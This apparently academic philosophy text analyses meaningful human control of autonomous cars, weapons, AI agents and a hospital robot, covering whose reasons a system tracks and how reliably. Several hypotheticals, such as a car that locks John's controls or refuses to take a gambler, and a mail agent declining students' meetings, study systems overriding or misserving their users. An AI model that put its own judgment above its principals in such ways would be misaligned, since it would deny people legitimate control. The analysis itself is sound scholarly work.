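The argument is valid, and a critic could produce a similar one for any design norm. But the conclusion depends on all four premises. The first premise states the value, and someone can accept it while rejecting the second or the fourth. These two are bridging premises, additional claims that let us infer a specific norm from a general requirement and the facts. The third is a question for ethologists. The fourth is partly scientific, since observers can record how often hens stretch and turn in cages of different sizes, but those records don't determine how much restriction is acceptable.

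Adding premises also makes it too easy to produce a valid argument. Anyone who adds "if the housing must respect the welfare of hens, its walls must be blue" can deduce that the walls must be blue. The person who thinks of welfare as freedom from stress can also make a valid argument, with a different second premise and conclusion. If the two conclusions conflict, at least one argument has a false premise, but their validity does not show which.

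The critic might answer that the missing premises are part of what the requirement means, so anyone who fully understood "welfare" would accept them. It is hard to believe that a figure such as 450 is part of that meaning. The claim is more plausible for the second premise, but people who disagree about whether welfare is a matter of natural behaviour or of feelings do not seem to misunderstand the word. Writing the premise into the requirement would not remove their disagreement either, because some people who accepted "respect the welfare of hens" would reject the longer version.

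Still, the critic's exercise helps because it shows people where they disagree. Two regulators may find that they share the second premise and differ only over the fourth, in which case a study of hens' movements might bring them closer. If they differ over the second, the study will probably not help. In his lecture, Van de Poel noted that stakeholders can produce very different values hierarchies for the same project, then recommended the hierarchy as a way to locate disagreements. In the 2013 chapter he also argued that designers should make these judgements public when their designs affect other people.

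The premises then need their own support. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying and balancing principles in medical ethics both depend on claims about what is good and bad for human beings, and so require a theory of the good. Richardson looks for support in the other norms a person accepts, and doubts that the search has a natural end. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, Garver quotes Richardson's view that the deliberator ends the argument, rather than some ultimate principle.

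It may even be impossible to write down all the premises. Furlan defends the "uncodifiability thesis", which holds that no finite or reasonable list could include every exception to a general moral principle. If he is right, people can still write the fourth premise, but it will probably turn out to be false for some breed of hen or type of housing.

Richardson has since gone further, arguing that in some cases there is no right answer until people create one. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, describes the three steps of this account. First, two people, one of whom has an indeterminate right against the other, work out together how to respect it. Their solution then gains wider acceptance, and finally the moral community as a whole ratifies it as a new norm. A manufacturer that wrote its own norm for passing cyclists without involving any cyclists would not have completed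 the first step.

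## Should a system respond to the reasons people act on or the reasons they ought to act on?

The tracking condition refers to "human moral reasons" but does not define a reason. A reason could be whatever moves a person to act or whatever ought to move them. An engineer has to know which, because people often want to do things they have no good reason to do.

Kozlovski defends the literature's broad use of "reason" for anything from an intention to a value, because preferences may matter most in one setting and norms in another. For example, a car might follow its owner's instructions about the destination but ignore the owner's goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. Both the instructions and the goal are reasons in this broad sense, so the designers need some other basis for treating them differently.

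### One car, five kinds of reason

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a single turn of the wheel can have many explanations. A car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, plans to go home, and wants to sleep well and do her job properly the next day.

The reasons people act on are usually the ones they ought to act on, but the two can differ. Suppose the driver is going home at 11 pm in a fully automated car. She tells it to take the next exit, which she believes is the quickest way, but roadworks have made that route slow. The second exit is quicker, but the road from it runs through a village that bans through traffic at night. The third exit is the longest way, on smooth roads where she could sleep.

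| If a reason is… | here it is… | and the car should… |
|---|---|---|
| an intention | to take the next exit | make the turns the driver asks for |
| a plan | to get home soon | take the quickest route, whatever turn she asks for |
| a goal | to be rested for work | take the route on which she will sleep best |
| a norm | the ban on through traffic | keep off roads that are closed to through traffic |
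| a value | the villagers' peace and quiet | keep away from houses at night, even where traffic is legal |

No car can follow all five rules on this trip. Even the driver's own intention, plan and goal lead to three different exits.

A similar conflict arose in a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla Model S on autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that the driver wanted both to leave the driving to the car and to arrive safely. The car let him take his hands off the wheel. To serve his wish to arrive safely, it would have had to detect that he was not responding to its warnings, slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane.

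### Motivating and normative reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that intentions, plans, goals, norms and values are not strictly reasons, and instead distinguishes two kinds of reason. The first, a motivating reason, is the consideration for which a person acts or wants to act. On Donald Davidson's influential account, it consists of a desire and a belief, such as a driver's desire to get home soon and belief that the next exit is the quickest way.

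A normative reason is a consideration that really counts for or against an action. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, and a fact can count against an action even if nobody knows about it. The roadworks are a normative reason to stay on the motorway, even though the driver does not know about them.

When people make no mistakes, the reasons they act on are the reasons they ought to act on. But they can be wrong about the facts, as the driver is, or wrong about what the facts justify. Kozlovski imagines a passenger who wants the car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. The neighbour may really have wronged the passenger, but that does not justify destroying the flowers.

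Veluwenkamp argues that motivating and normative reasons both occur at every distance from the action, so the distinction between them does not match the one between a driver's immediate intentions and more remote things such as laws and values. The driver can be mistaken about which way to steer, and also about whether an early night will help her career.

Much of the literature uses "reason" in the motivating sense. Veluwenkamp quotes Calvert and colleagues, who use the word to mean "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior". He also cites Steven Umbrello, who wants a smart home's climate control to vary with its occupants' moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp would have it vary with the moral reasons they have, because people sometimes reason badly.

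### The commander who breaks the law

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say which kind of reason they mean, and one of their examples shows why it matters. A military commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon satisfies both tracking and tracing. It responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to. She is clearly culpable, so there is no responsibility gap. They accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad goals.

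Earlier in the same paper, however, they agree with critics who say that current military robots fail the tracking condition. One of their reasons is that these robots "cannot track the reasoning required by international law", which covers military necessity, proportionate force and the distinction between civilians and combatants. They say that such a robot would not be under meaningful human control if it could start an attack without supervision in an unstructured environment. They therefore count the inability to follow the law against the robots but not against the commander's weapon.

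This might be because the robots would decide for themselves when to attack, whereas the commander decided to use her weapon and knew its limits. That explanation works well if she sends it against a single target in an empty desert, but less well if she releases it in a crowded town without caring whom it hits, which the example doesn't rule out.

The two statements can also be reconciled if the relevant reasons are those of whoever deploys the weapon. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians does not track the reasons of a law-abiding commander, who wants to spare them, but it does track those of an unlawful commander, who has no such aim. This reading would give designers a strange guideline, because a commander could bring a weapon under meaningful human control by ceasing to care about civilians, and a manufacturer could meet the condition by selling to less scrupulous customers. The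 reading also fits badly with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that identifying the relevant reasons means establishing which norms a system should follow.

If tracking concerns normative reasons, the presence of civilians counts against the attack whether or not the commander cares. Her weapon then fails the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on it is wrong. One could defend the verdict by treating the commander as part of the system. She could have responded to the law by not launching the weapon, and in Fischer's theory people are responsible for wrongdoing when they were able to respond to the reasons they ignored. This defence covers the decision to launch, but if a bus full of civilians arrived ten minutes later, nobody might be able to call the weapon back, and the weapon itself could not respond to their presence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also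 do not argue this way, since they appeal to the reasons the commander actually has. The two statements therefore fit together best if tracking concerns motivating reasons, though they would probably not welcome the consequences of that reading.

### Veluwenkamp's case for normative reasons

Veluwenkamp argues that the theory behind the tracking condition already commits it to normative reasons:

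1. The condition gets part of its plausibility from theories of personal responsibility, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, so it should concern the same kind of reasons as they do.
2. Philosophers developed those theories to distinguish people who control their actions from people who do not, such as someone under hypnosis or a drug addict with irresistible cravings.
3. The addict has motivating reasons and acts on them. She wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one.
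4. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, such as the better life she would have. The theories must therefore concern normative reasons.
5. The tracking condition must concern normative reasons too.

The argument is convincing about people, but extending it to machines is harder to justify. A carpenter's hammer does not respond to normative reasons, and the carpenter is still responsible for what he does with it. Perhaps a driver must be able to respond to normative reasons, while her car only needs to carry out her decisions faithfully. This arrangement works as long as she is making the decisions. If a child runs into the road while she is asleep, she cannot respond, so the car has to. Veluwenkamp's conclusion is therefore most plausible for autonomous systems, which the condition was meant for.

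The conclusion also depends on what normative reasons are. Reason internalists, such as Bernard Williams, hold that a person's normative reasons are always related to their motivations. Some internalists think everyone would have the same motivations under ideal conditions. Veluwenkamp replies that a system should then track those ideal motivations, so tracking people's actual intentions would still be a mistake. Other internalists accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to be good. If they are right, the unlawful commander may have no reason to obey the law, and her weapon might meet the requirement whether it has to respond to the reasons she acts on or the reasons she ought to act on. In response to these internalists, Veluwenkamp claims only to have made an assumption of the framework explicit.

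### Reasons that belong to one person

Tracking is harder to use for finding out who is responsible if it concerns normative reasons. Agent-relative reasons hold for one person and not for everyone. If a woman visits a patient in hospital because the patient is her mother, her reason is agent-relative, since a stranger does not share it. If she visits because it would make the patient happy, her reason is agent-neutral, since it applies equally to anyone who could visit and have the same effect.

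Thomas Nagel's 1970 test separates agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons by writing each reason as a general formula for any person *p*. A reason is agent-relative if the formula mentions *p*, as in "The patient is *p*'s mother", and agent-neutral if it does not, as in "A visit would make the patient happy".

Classical utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, so for them all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have better results, often disagree. They may hold that a person has a reason not to steal even if refraining leads other people to steal more, because that reason concerns the person's own conduct rather than the total amount of theft.

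Veluwenkamp argues that the framework conflicts with the utilitarian view:

- **P1.** An account of meaningful human control should tell people who is responsible when a system causes harm.
- **P2.** The tracking condition plays an important role in identifying that person.
- **P3.** If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
- **C.** The account is therefore incompatible with theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

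Veluwenkamp bases P1 on the worry about responsibility gaps. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use autonomous weapons unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Veluwenkamp adds that other people must also be able to find out who that person is. Suppose a weapon counted as under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. If it killed someone unjustly, that definition would not help anyone identify who should answer for the death.

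To support P2, he cites the framework's defenders. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying the people whose reasons are at stake helps determine who controls a system, and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues say that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions.

To illustrate P3, suppose an automated car swerves to avoid a child and injures a cyclist. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the danger to the child and the danger to the cyclist are reasons for the driver, the programmer and the road authority alike. The car's response to the child therefore does not show whose reasons it was tracking. Motivating reasons do not cause this problem, because they are beliefs and desires, which always belong to someone.

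A utilitarian might object that the same reason can require different things of different people. For example, the programmer should have tested the steering, and the driver should have stayed alert. These differences help establish who is responsible, but they concern people's roles and what they could have known, which the tracing condition already covers. P3 therefore seems right. The problem may also extend beyond utilitarianism, because some deontologists accept that many reasons are agent-neutral, possibly including most of the reasons that matter in traffic.

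Veluwenkamp describes three ways forward:

- Defenders of the framework can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. This would commit them to rejecting many versions of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.
- They can say that systems should track motivating reasons. This is compatible with any theory of normative reasons, but they could no longer rely on theories of personal responsibility for support.
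- They can give up P2. The tracking condition would then require a system to respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp prefers to give up P2, which gives a sensible result for the unlawful commander. Her weapon fails the tracking condition because it cannot respond to the presence of civilians, and she is responsible because she understood what it would do. But then she is responsible for a weapon that is not under meaningful human control. If the point of such control is to keep people responsible, it is unclear why it should require tracking at all. A defender could answer that tracking makes systems behave better, but this would give the condition a different purpose from its original one.

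### The gambler's car

Kozlovski objects that a system should not always ignore motivating reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells an automated car to drive to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse, because this is a terrible decision. Kozlovski thinks the car would be right to refuse to run over the flower bed, but doubts it should refuse to take the gambler to the casino.

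A defender of normative reasons could reply that respecting a person's choice is itself a normative reason. The gambler's choice to go to the casino counts in favour of taking him there, even if gambling is bad for him. The car can therefore obey him while tracking only normative reasons.

The reply answers the objection, but it does not settle how much a person's choice should count. The passenger who wanted revenge also made a choice. Harm to other people does not clearly separate the cases, because the gambler's child will suffer if the money is lost. Perhaps it matters that the car itself would crush the flowers but would only take the gambler to a place where he could do harm. His addiction may also matter. Veluwenkamp uses addiction as an example of being unable to respond to good reasons, so the gambler's choice may deserve less respect than the choice of someone who gambles for fun.

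Three design teams could agree that only normative reasons count and still write different rules:

- A team that cares only about well-being might have the car refuse any trip that it expects to do more harm than good.
- A team that gives great weight to personal freedom might have the car take adults anywhere they may legally go.
- A team that believes parents have special duties to their children might have the car refuse this gambler but drive a childless one to the same casino.

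The premise that only normative reasons count rules out a car that runs over flower beds simply because its passenger wants it to, but it does not settle whether the car should drive the gambler. To decide that, designers need a bridging premise from first-order ethics, the part of moral philosophy about which actions are right and why. They could avoid judging each trip by having the car ignore all reasons to do with destinations, an exclusion that Kozlovski discusses as part of a "moral operational design domain". But they would still need a moral argument for that exclusion.

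The choice of normative reasons also affects how engineers can find out what to build. They can investigate motivating reasons by asking passengers what they want or watching what passengers do. A survey could also show how many people think the gambler's choice outweighs his child's education, but not whether they are right.

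## Whose reasons count, and whose prevail in a conflict?

A team that has chosen between motivating and normative reasons still has to decide whose reasons its system should follow. Kozlovski calls this a primary challenge in meeting the tracking condition, along with deciding what to do when the reasons conflict.

In the abstract of the founding 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the moral reasons "of the humans designing and deploying the system". Their tracking condition has no such restriction and leaves open whose reasons count. But the people they go on to list, from designers to policy-makers, all help to produce or govern the system, which a pedestrian does not.

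### People who neither design nor deploy

Suppose a blind woman is waiting to cross a road without traffic lights. An automated car stops for her, but its electric motor is silent, so she needs an audible signal to know it has stopped. No law requires one, and neither the manufacturer nor the owner has thought of her. The silent car meets the requirement to respond to moral reasons if only the reasons that move designers, deployers and lawmakers count, but fails it if every relevant human reason counts.

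Patients and civilians can be in the same position. A hospital may use a scheduling program to keep its operating theatres full, while a patient wants a date when her family can look after her. Civilians in an enemy town did not build the weapon flying over them and could not vote for the legislature that regulates it. On the narrow reading, their safety depends on the commander's concern for them and on the governments that agreed to the laws of war.

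Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples support both the view that affected people's interests count directly and the view that they count only through laws and customs. Their automated car follows the rules that society sets through public authorities, and some unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, so a pedestrian's interests reach the car through a rule or a custom. But they also want a healthcare robot to respond to its user's signs of distress, which gives a patient direct influence. Nozick's conditionals can separate the two views. An affected person's interests count directly if the system must behave differently when that person's needs change but the law, the customs and the deployer's wishes stay the same.

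The narrow reading is less harsh if tracking concerns normative reasons. The car's manufacturer has a reason to help blind pedestrians whether or not it has thought of them, so the woman's need counts as one of its own reasons. Membership would then affect who decides what people's interests are more than it affects whose interests count. For example, a hospital can treat a patient's comfort as its own concern and still let its managers decide what makes her comfortable.

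Recent papers differ on whose reasons a system should track. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as a way to uncover the will of the people behind a system, such as designers, legislators or decision-makers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) instead asks whether a system follows the justified reasons or expectations of the people it affects. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) accepts that a car may respond to people higher up the chain of control, but studies only the driver. That is a reasonable limit for an experiment, but a car that did well in it could still fail to respond to the reasons of anyone outside it.

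### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worried that, without an objective frame of reference, designers would choose the "relevant" reasons arbitrarily. Their proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour.

One of the scale's two main sources is the traffic psychologist John Michon's 1985 model, which divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, with each level constraining the one below. For example, a driver decides to go home, then to overtake, then to turn the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this model sets too low a standard for control. Under it, a driver could count as in control because the car follows her general plan, even if she does not understand how it does so. Software could also count as a controller, though nobody can hold software responsible.

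The second source is the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intentions. People have intentions about the present and the future, and those about the future usually belong to plans. Plans coordinate what a person does over time without being reconsidered at every step. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms, like plans, coordinate more immediate intentions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore extend the scale beyond one driver's plans to norms and values, which several people can share. Reasons at the near (proximal) end typically belong to drivers and other users, while those at the far (distal) end typically belong to society and to governments, which express them in laws.

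Distance depends on time and complexity. A plan to drive home consists of many smaller intentions to turn, brake and change lanes, and it affects the car only through them. The person with the plan need not form all these intentions herself. A bus passenger, for example, can plan to reach the station without any view about the steering. The scale is relative. A steering command from Earth may take 14 minutes to affect a vehicle on Mars, but it is still more proximal than the plan for the expedition.

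Baum and colleagues show why distal reasons matter for AI agents with their example of a research-group leader whose agent answers her mail. The agent declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the topic is peripheral. Each refusal is defensible, but over a week most of them fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring students and would reject this pattern if she saw it. The agent responds well to the reasons bearing on each message but badly to the more distal reason her commitment provides.

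### Lucy and John

To show how an engineer might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer an algorithm with two rules:

1. Set aside any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and allow all the others.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

They illustrate it with two stories. Lucy is driving home through thick fog on a winter night. She distrusts technology, so she has left the autopilot off. The car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves around a wreck she has not seen. The car had let Lucy drive because her wish to do so did not conflict with any more distal reason. If a regulation had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car would have stopped her under rule 1. It overrode her intention to keep going straight because that intention conflicted with a more distal reason, her plan to get home safely.

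John reaches the same wreck on autopilot after a long day at work. He knows that he ought to stop and help but does not feel like it. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the wheel and pedals, parks itself with its hazard lights on, and calls the emergency services, while a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and help. His intention to accelerate and his plan to go home both conflict with the legal duty to rescue, which is more distal than either.

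Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that this algorithm puts safety before individual freedom. The simplest way to put freedom first is to reverse the algorithm's order completely. John then drives home, which a defender of individual freedom might accept. But Lucy's car follows her intention to go straight and hits the wreck, which serves nobody's freedom, including hers.

A more sensible policy would reverse the order only between people, so that a driver's plans would outrank the government's rules but Lucy's plan would still outrank her momentary intention.

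| Policy | Lucy | John |
|---|---|---|
| Distal reasons first | The car avoids the wreck | The car makes him stop |
| Proximal reasons first | The car hits the wreck | He drives on |
| The driver's plans first, then the driver's intentions, then the law | The car avoids the wreck | He drives on |

The last policy differs from the original algorithm only in John's case, because his conflict is of a different kind from Lucy's. Lucy wants two things that conflict, and she would probably be glad the car overrode her once she saw the wreck. John understands the situation and disagrees with what the law requires of him. The scale represents both cases as a conflict between a nearer and a farther reason, even though overriding Lucy carries out her wishes and overriding John goes against his.

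### What distance leaves out

Equally distal reasons are a problem for the algorithm. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, mention a driver who briefly mounts a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. Suppose traffic law forbids driving on the pavement and also requires drivers to make way for ambulances. These legal requirements are equally distal, so the algorithm's rule 1 excludes neither and its rule 2 cannot choose between them. The research-group leader may face the same problem when a student urgently needs her on the day her funder expects a report. Even if two reasons were never at exactly the same distance, whether the driver should make way for the ambulance would depend on a tiny difference in distance that nobody knows how to measure.

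The algorithm also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose a driver is taking a badly bleeding passenger to hospital, and the shortest route uses a street closed to through traffic at night so that residents can sleep. The ban is more distal than the driver's plan, so the car takes the longer route. Its designers could reply that saving a life is a value, and that values are more distal than traffic rules. The car would then use the closed street, as it should.

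This reply makes the algorithm too easy to manipulate, because the result would depend on who described the reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves point out that reasons at several distances can usually explain the same action. John could describe his wish to go home as an exercise of personal liberty, which is also a value, and the wish would then outrank the duty to rescue.

Unjust laws raise the same difficulty. If a government forbade cars to carry members of a persecuted minority after dark, the algorithm would make the car refuse them, because the law is more distal than the driver's wish to help. The designers could again appeal to a value, this time justice, but they would then have to judge which laws are unjust, and they could not do that by comparing how distal the reasons are.

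The algorithm goes wrong in all these cases because it takes a scale that describes how reasons influence behaviour and uses it to decide which reason should win. A law may deserve priority because a legislature passed it fairly or because it protects other people, but not merely because it is remote from the act of driving. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not claim otherwise. They present the algorithm as one of several possible examples and say they are not necessarily campaigning for cars like John's. They write that it remains a normative question which reasons a system should track, and that "reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree" about it.

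### Putting the operator first

To settle that question, designers need a membership rule, which says whose reasons count, and a priority rule, which says whose prevail in a conflict. Someone's reasons can count without prevailing, as when a hospital considers everyone a treatment affects but lets the patient make the final decision.

The simplest priority rule favours the operator, or whoever deploys the system. Wood (2026) makes the best case for it in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He argues that a weapon can extend its user's will even if nobody can guide it after launch, provided the user set its targets and limits in advance. The user is responsible for the weapon because the user decides what it is for.

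Wood's example is an office thermostat that senses how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. The thermostat has not tracked Wood's moral reason to keep the room warm. But he insists that he controlled it throughout and that the failure was his, perhaps because he forgot about his colleague. On this view, other people's needs create duties for the operator, but a system doesn't have to respond to those needs to be under the operator's control.

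That seems right for the thermostat, because Wood knew who was coming and could have changed the setting that morning. It is less convincing for a car that meets thousands of strangers, because no owner can foresee what each of them will need. Wood also assumes that designers and deployers act in good faith and try to obey the law. Without that assumption, putting the operator first gives strangers no protection.

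In Baum and colleagues' version, other people count through the operator's roles. Their example is a research-group leader who supervises students, works with collaborators, speaks to journalists and belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules. Each role gives her reasons, which she writes into an agenda for the agent before it starts work. Students therefore count because she supervises them. Other people must also be able to challenge the agenda, and those whom the agent affects can contribute when she reviews its work.

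The same idea is meant to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that we cannot tell who is responsible for a system from the agent-neutral reasons it tracks. Confidentiality may matter to everyone, but it is on this agenda because of this person's job, so the agent is tracking her reasons. The answer works if there is a single principal, the person who delegates the task. On a public road, several people's roles may include protecting the same child, so we cannot tell from roles alone whose reasons the car is tracking. Baum and colleagues accept this limit and restrict their framework to cases with a single principal. They also expect reasonable principals in comparable positions to write different agendas, so the rule leaves some freedom even where it applies.

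### Counting everyone affected

Suryana and colleagues take the opposite approach in their study of trajectories, the paths a car might follow. They hold that ignoring any relevant person's reasons undermines meaningful human control. Their simulated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 kilometres an hour on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker cares about compliance, a driver about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

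For each trajectory *T*, the score is

S(*T*) = B × (w₁S₁(*T*) + w₂S₂(*T*) + w₃S₃(*T*)).

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ measure from 0 to 1 how well the trajectory satisfies each person, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The factor B is 1 when the weights are equal, lower when they are uneven, and 0 when any person's weight is 0.

With equal weights, the small-gap overtake ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Other weights favoured other trajectories, and small changes in the weights sometimes changed the winner. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine which weights are ethically appropriate. The factor B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and cannot change which one wins. It may discourage designers from choosing lopsided weights, but it does not help the cyclist further once they have chosen.

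Equal weights do not guarantee equal treatment either, because the result also depends on how each score falls. By the study's formulas, a car 1.75 metres over the line, in the middle of the oncoming lane, still scores about 0.70 for compliance, but the driver's score falls to about 0.14 ten seconds after their patience runs out behind the cyclist. The model therefore penalises waiting more heavily than breaking the law. Suryana and colleagues note that police might see compliance as all or nothing, which would make overtaking look much worse.

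The formulas also treat the driver as fully satisfied whenever the car is far enough from the cyclist. A car that dropped well back would soon get the highest score for all three people, although its driver would still be moving at only 5 kilometres an hour. The study did not include this option among its four trajectories. A person can thus be included and still have little influence, because the formula represents something other than what that person wants.

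The choice of whom to include can change how much weight each reason gets. Suppose designers add a passenger who is also in a hurry and again give everyone equal weight. Compliance falls from a third of the total weight to a quarter, and speed rises from a third to a half, although nothing on the road has changed. Including everyone affected is an appealing way to decide whose reasons count, but designers still need a separate rule for whose reasons prevail.

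Guaranteeing each person a minimum avoids ranking people only if all the minimums can be met together. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach by having the car look for a new trajectory whenever its behaviour falls below someone's minimum. The cyclist's minimum therefore limits how much danger a gain for the driver can offset. But if the policymaker's minimum is full compliance and the driver's is a short journey, there may be no trajectory that satisfies both. Somebody must then choose whose minimum to lower, which means ranking them after all.

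### Putting the law or the people at risk first

Giving priority to people with legal authority would settle many of these conflicts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this position on traffic rules, and the original two-rule algorithm usually has the same effect. The main advantage of this approach is that everyone can know the rules in advance and nobody's car gets private exceptions. Public authority may also justify a norm in its own right. The main objection is that laws can be unjust, outdated or incomplete, as in the case of the blind pedestrian. Even a car that puts the law first may also be driven unlawfully. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) expected the car to stay behind a cyclist and the driver to take over and pass when time was short. The driver's reasons therefore prevail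 unless the car can lock its controls, as John's can.

The last candidate favours those who bear the risk. On the simulated road, the driver risked being late and the cyclist risked injury, yet equal weights selected the trajectory that passed closest to the cyclist. Intuitively, the person with more to lose should have more say. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) treats risk-bearers as a distinct group. It holds that people whose autonomy is at risk should have the information and opportunity to agree to a system's use or opt out, and that relevant people should be able to stop or avoid a malfunctioning robo-taxi.

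Consent works well for a passenger, who can decline the ride. A pedestrian can opt out only by staying away from the street, and if every pedestrian had a veto, no automated car could drive through a town. Reducing one person's risk may also increase another's. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic and puts its own passenger in more danger.

Giving priority to the people at greatest risk would rule out almost every attack by an autonomous weapon, because those people are usually the enemy soldiers it targets, who would never agree to it. A pacifist might welcome that result, but anyone who thinks some attacks are justified must explain why risks to civilians should restrain a weapon in a way that risks to soldiers do not. The laws of war draw that distinction on moral grounds, and the amount of risk alone cannot justify it.

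## How much responsiveness is enough, and why does the answer change with the setting?

Teams that agree on whose reasons prevail may still disagree about how reliably a machine must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers may need "a reasonable threshold" for a particular purpose, but they do not say where to set it. The theory of responsibility behind the tracking condition contains three possible standards, which are easiest to compare on a single machine, such as a robot that stands in a hospital entrance, gives visitors directions and can call a member of staff. A visitor's distress is a reason for the robot to call someone.

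### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Fischer's early work distinguished two standards of reasons-responsiveness. The strong standard requires that a person would recognise and act on a sufficient reason to act differently whenever there was one. The weak standard requires this only in some possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains why neither standard worked. People who knowingly do wrong ignore a sufficient reason, so the strong standard would excuse them all. The weak standard would hold someone responsible even if their sensitivity to reasons was very limited or insane.

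Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard lies between these two. It demands more of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, than of reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate receptivity with a man called Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but does not see $1,001 or $5,000 as one. Eric gets one case right without grasping why the price matters. Moderate responsiveness therefore requires a pattern of recognition that another person could understand, and the pattern must include some moral reasons.

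The standard for reactivity is much lower. An agent meets it by reacting to a sufficient reason in just one possible case. In another of Coates and Swenson's examples, Marcia is depressed and leaves a friend stranded at the airport, even though she knows she should pick them up. She would have left her apartment to collect a million dollars or escape a fire, so she meets the standard and is responsible to some degree for letting her friend down.

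For the hospital robot, the three standards could become these design norms:

- **Strong:** call staff whenever a visitor is in distress.
- **Weak:** call staff in at least one possible situation where a visitor is in distress.
- **Moderate:** recognise distress in a consistent pattern, and call staff in at least one of those situations.

The moderate norm suits people better than machines. Marcia's friend wants to know whether to blame her, and people are often to blame when they see what they should do and fail to do it. A robot could meet the same norm by detecting weeping, panic and confusion, logging them all, and calling staff only when someone shouted "help". Nobody is asking whether to blame the robot, and logging a visitor's distress without calling staff does not help the visitor.

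Fischer and Ravizza accept a single case as enough because they think it shows a general capacity to react to any reason the person recognises. This inference is controversial even for people. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring more than one case. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses Alfred Mele's objection that weak reactivity is inadequate, and *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much stronger responsiveness. The inference clearly fails for software, because an engineer can write a rule for the word "help" and nothing else.

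The original objection to the strong standard does not apply to the robot either, since no wrongdoer escapes blame if a machine falls short. But the standard is hard to meet in practice because sensors miss things. A robot that called staff for every visitor would catch all the distress but take nurses away from their patients. Kozlovski holds that an appropriate response depends on the balance of all the relevant reasons, which here include those patients' needs. Designers will probably want a norm between the weak and strong ones, with a limit on false alarms, but Fischer and Ravizza did not intend their theory to set that limit.

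Coates and Swenson treat responsiveness as a matter of degree. They compare Marcia with Thomas, who breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a favourite film. Both meet the minimum standard, but Thomas seems more responsible. They explain that a person is more reactive the less the world would have to change for that person to act on a sufficient reason. By the same measure, a robot that would call staff if a visitor sobbed slightly louder is more responsive than one that would react only to a scream. But designers would still have to decide which differences are small, and it is not obvious whether a silent visitor or one who asks for help in Polish is more similar to the visitor who sobs.

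### Which mechanism, and which system?

All these standards hold fixed the mechanism that produced the action, so the result depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Brown, who is addicted to a highly pleasurable drug called Plezu. Suppose he would refuse it only if an especially strong reason gave him much more energy or focus. They say a different mechanism would then be operating, so his refusal would not show that his usual mechanism can react to reasons.

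McKenna objects that the mechanism might be the same one, able to react only to strong reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples and intuitions here and have no principle for telling mechanisms apart. Ishtiyaque Haji's principle is to hold fixed the person's values and the factors that give the desire its strength. Carolina Sartorio does without mechanisms. According to the Encyclopedia, she explains responsibility by the actual causes of behaviour, including the absence of reasons to act differently.

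A similar problem arises for a machine with an operator and a set of rules. Suppose the robot alone calls staff for 2 out of 10 distressed visitors, and a receptionist watching its camera feed notices 7 of the other 8. The robot scores 20% alone and 90% with the receptionist. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators in the mechanism, so for them the 90% figure matters.

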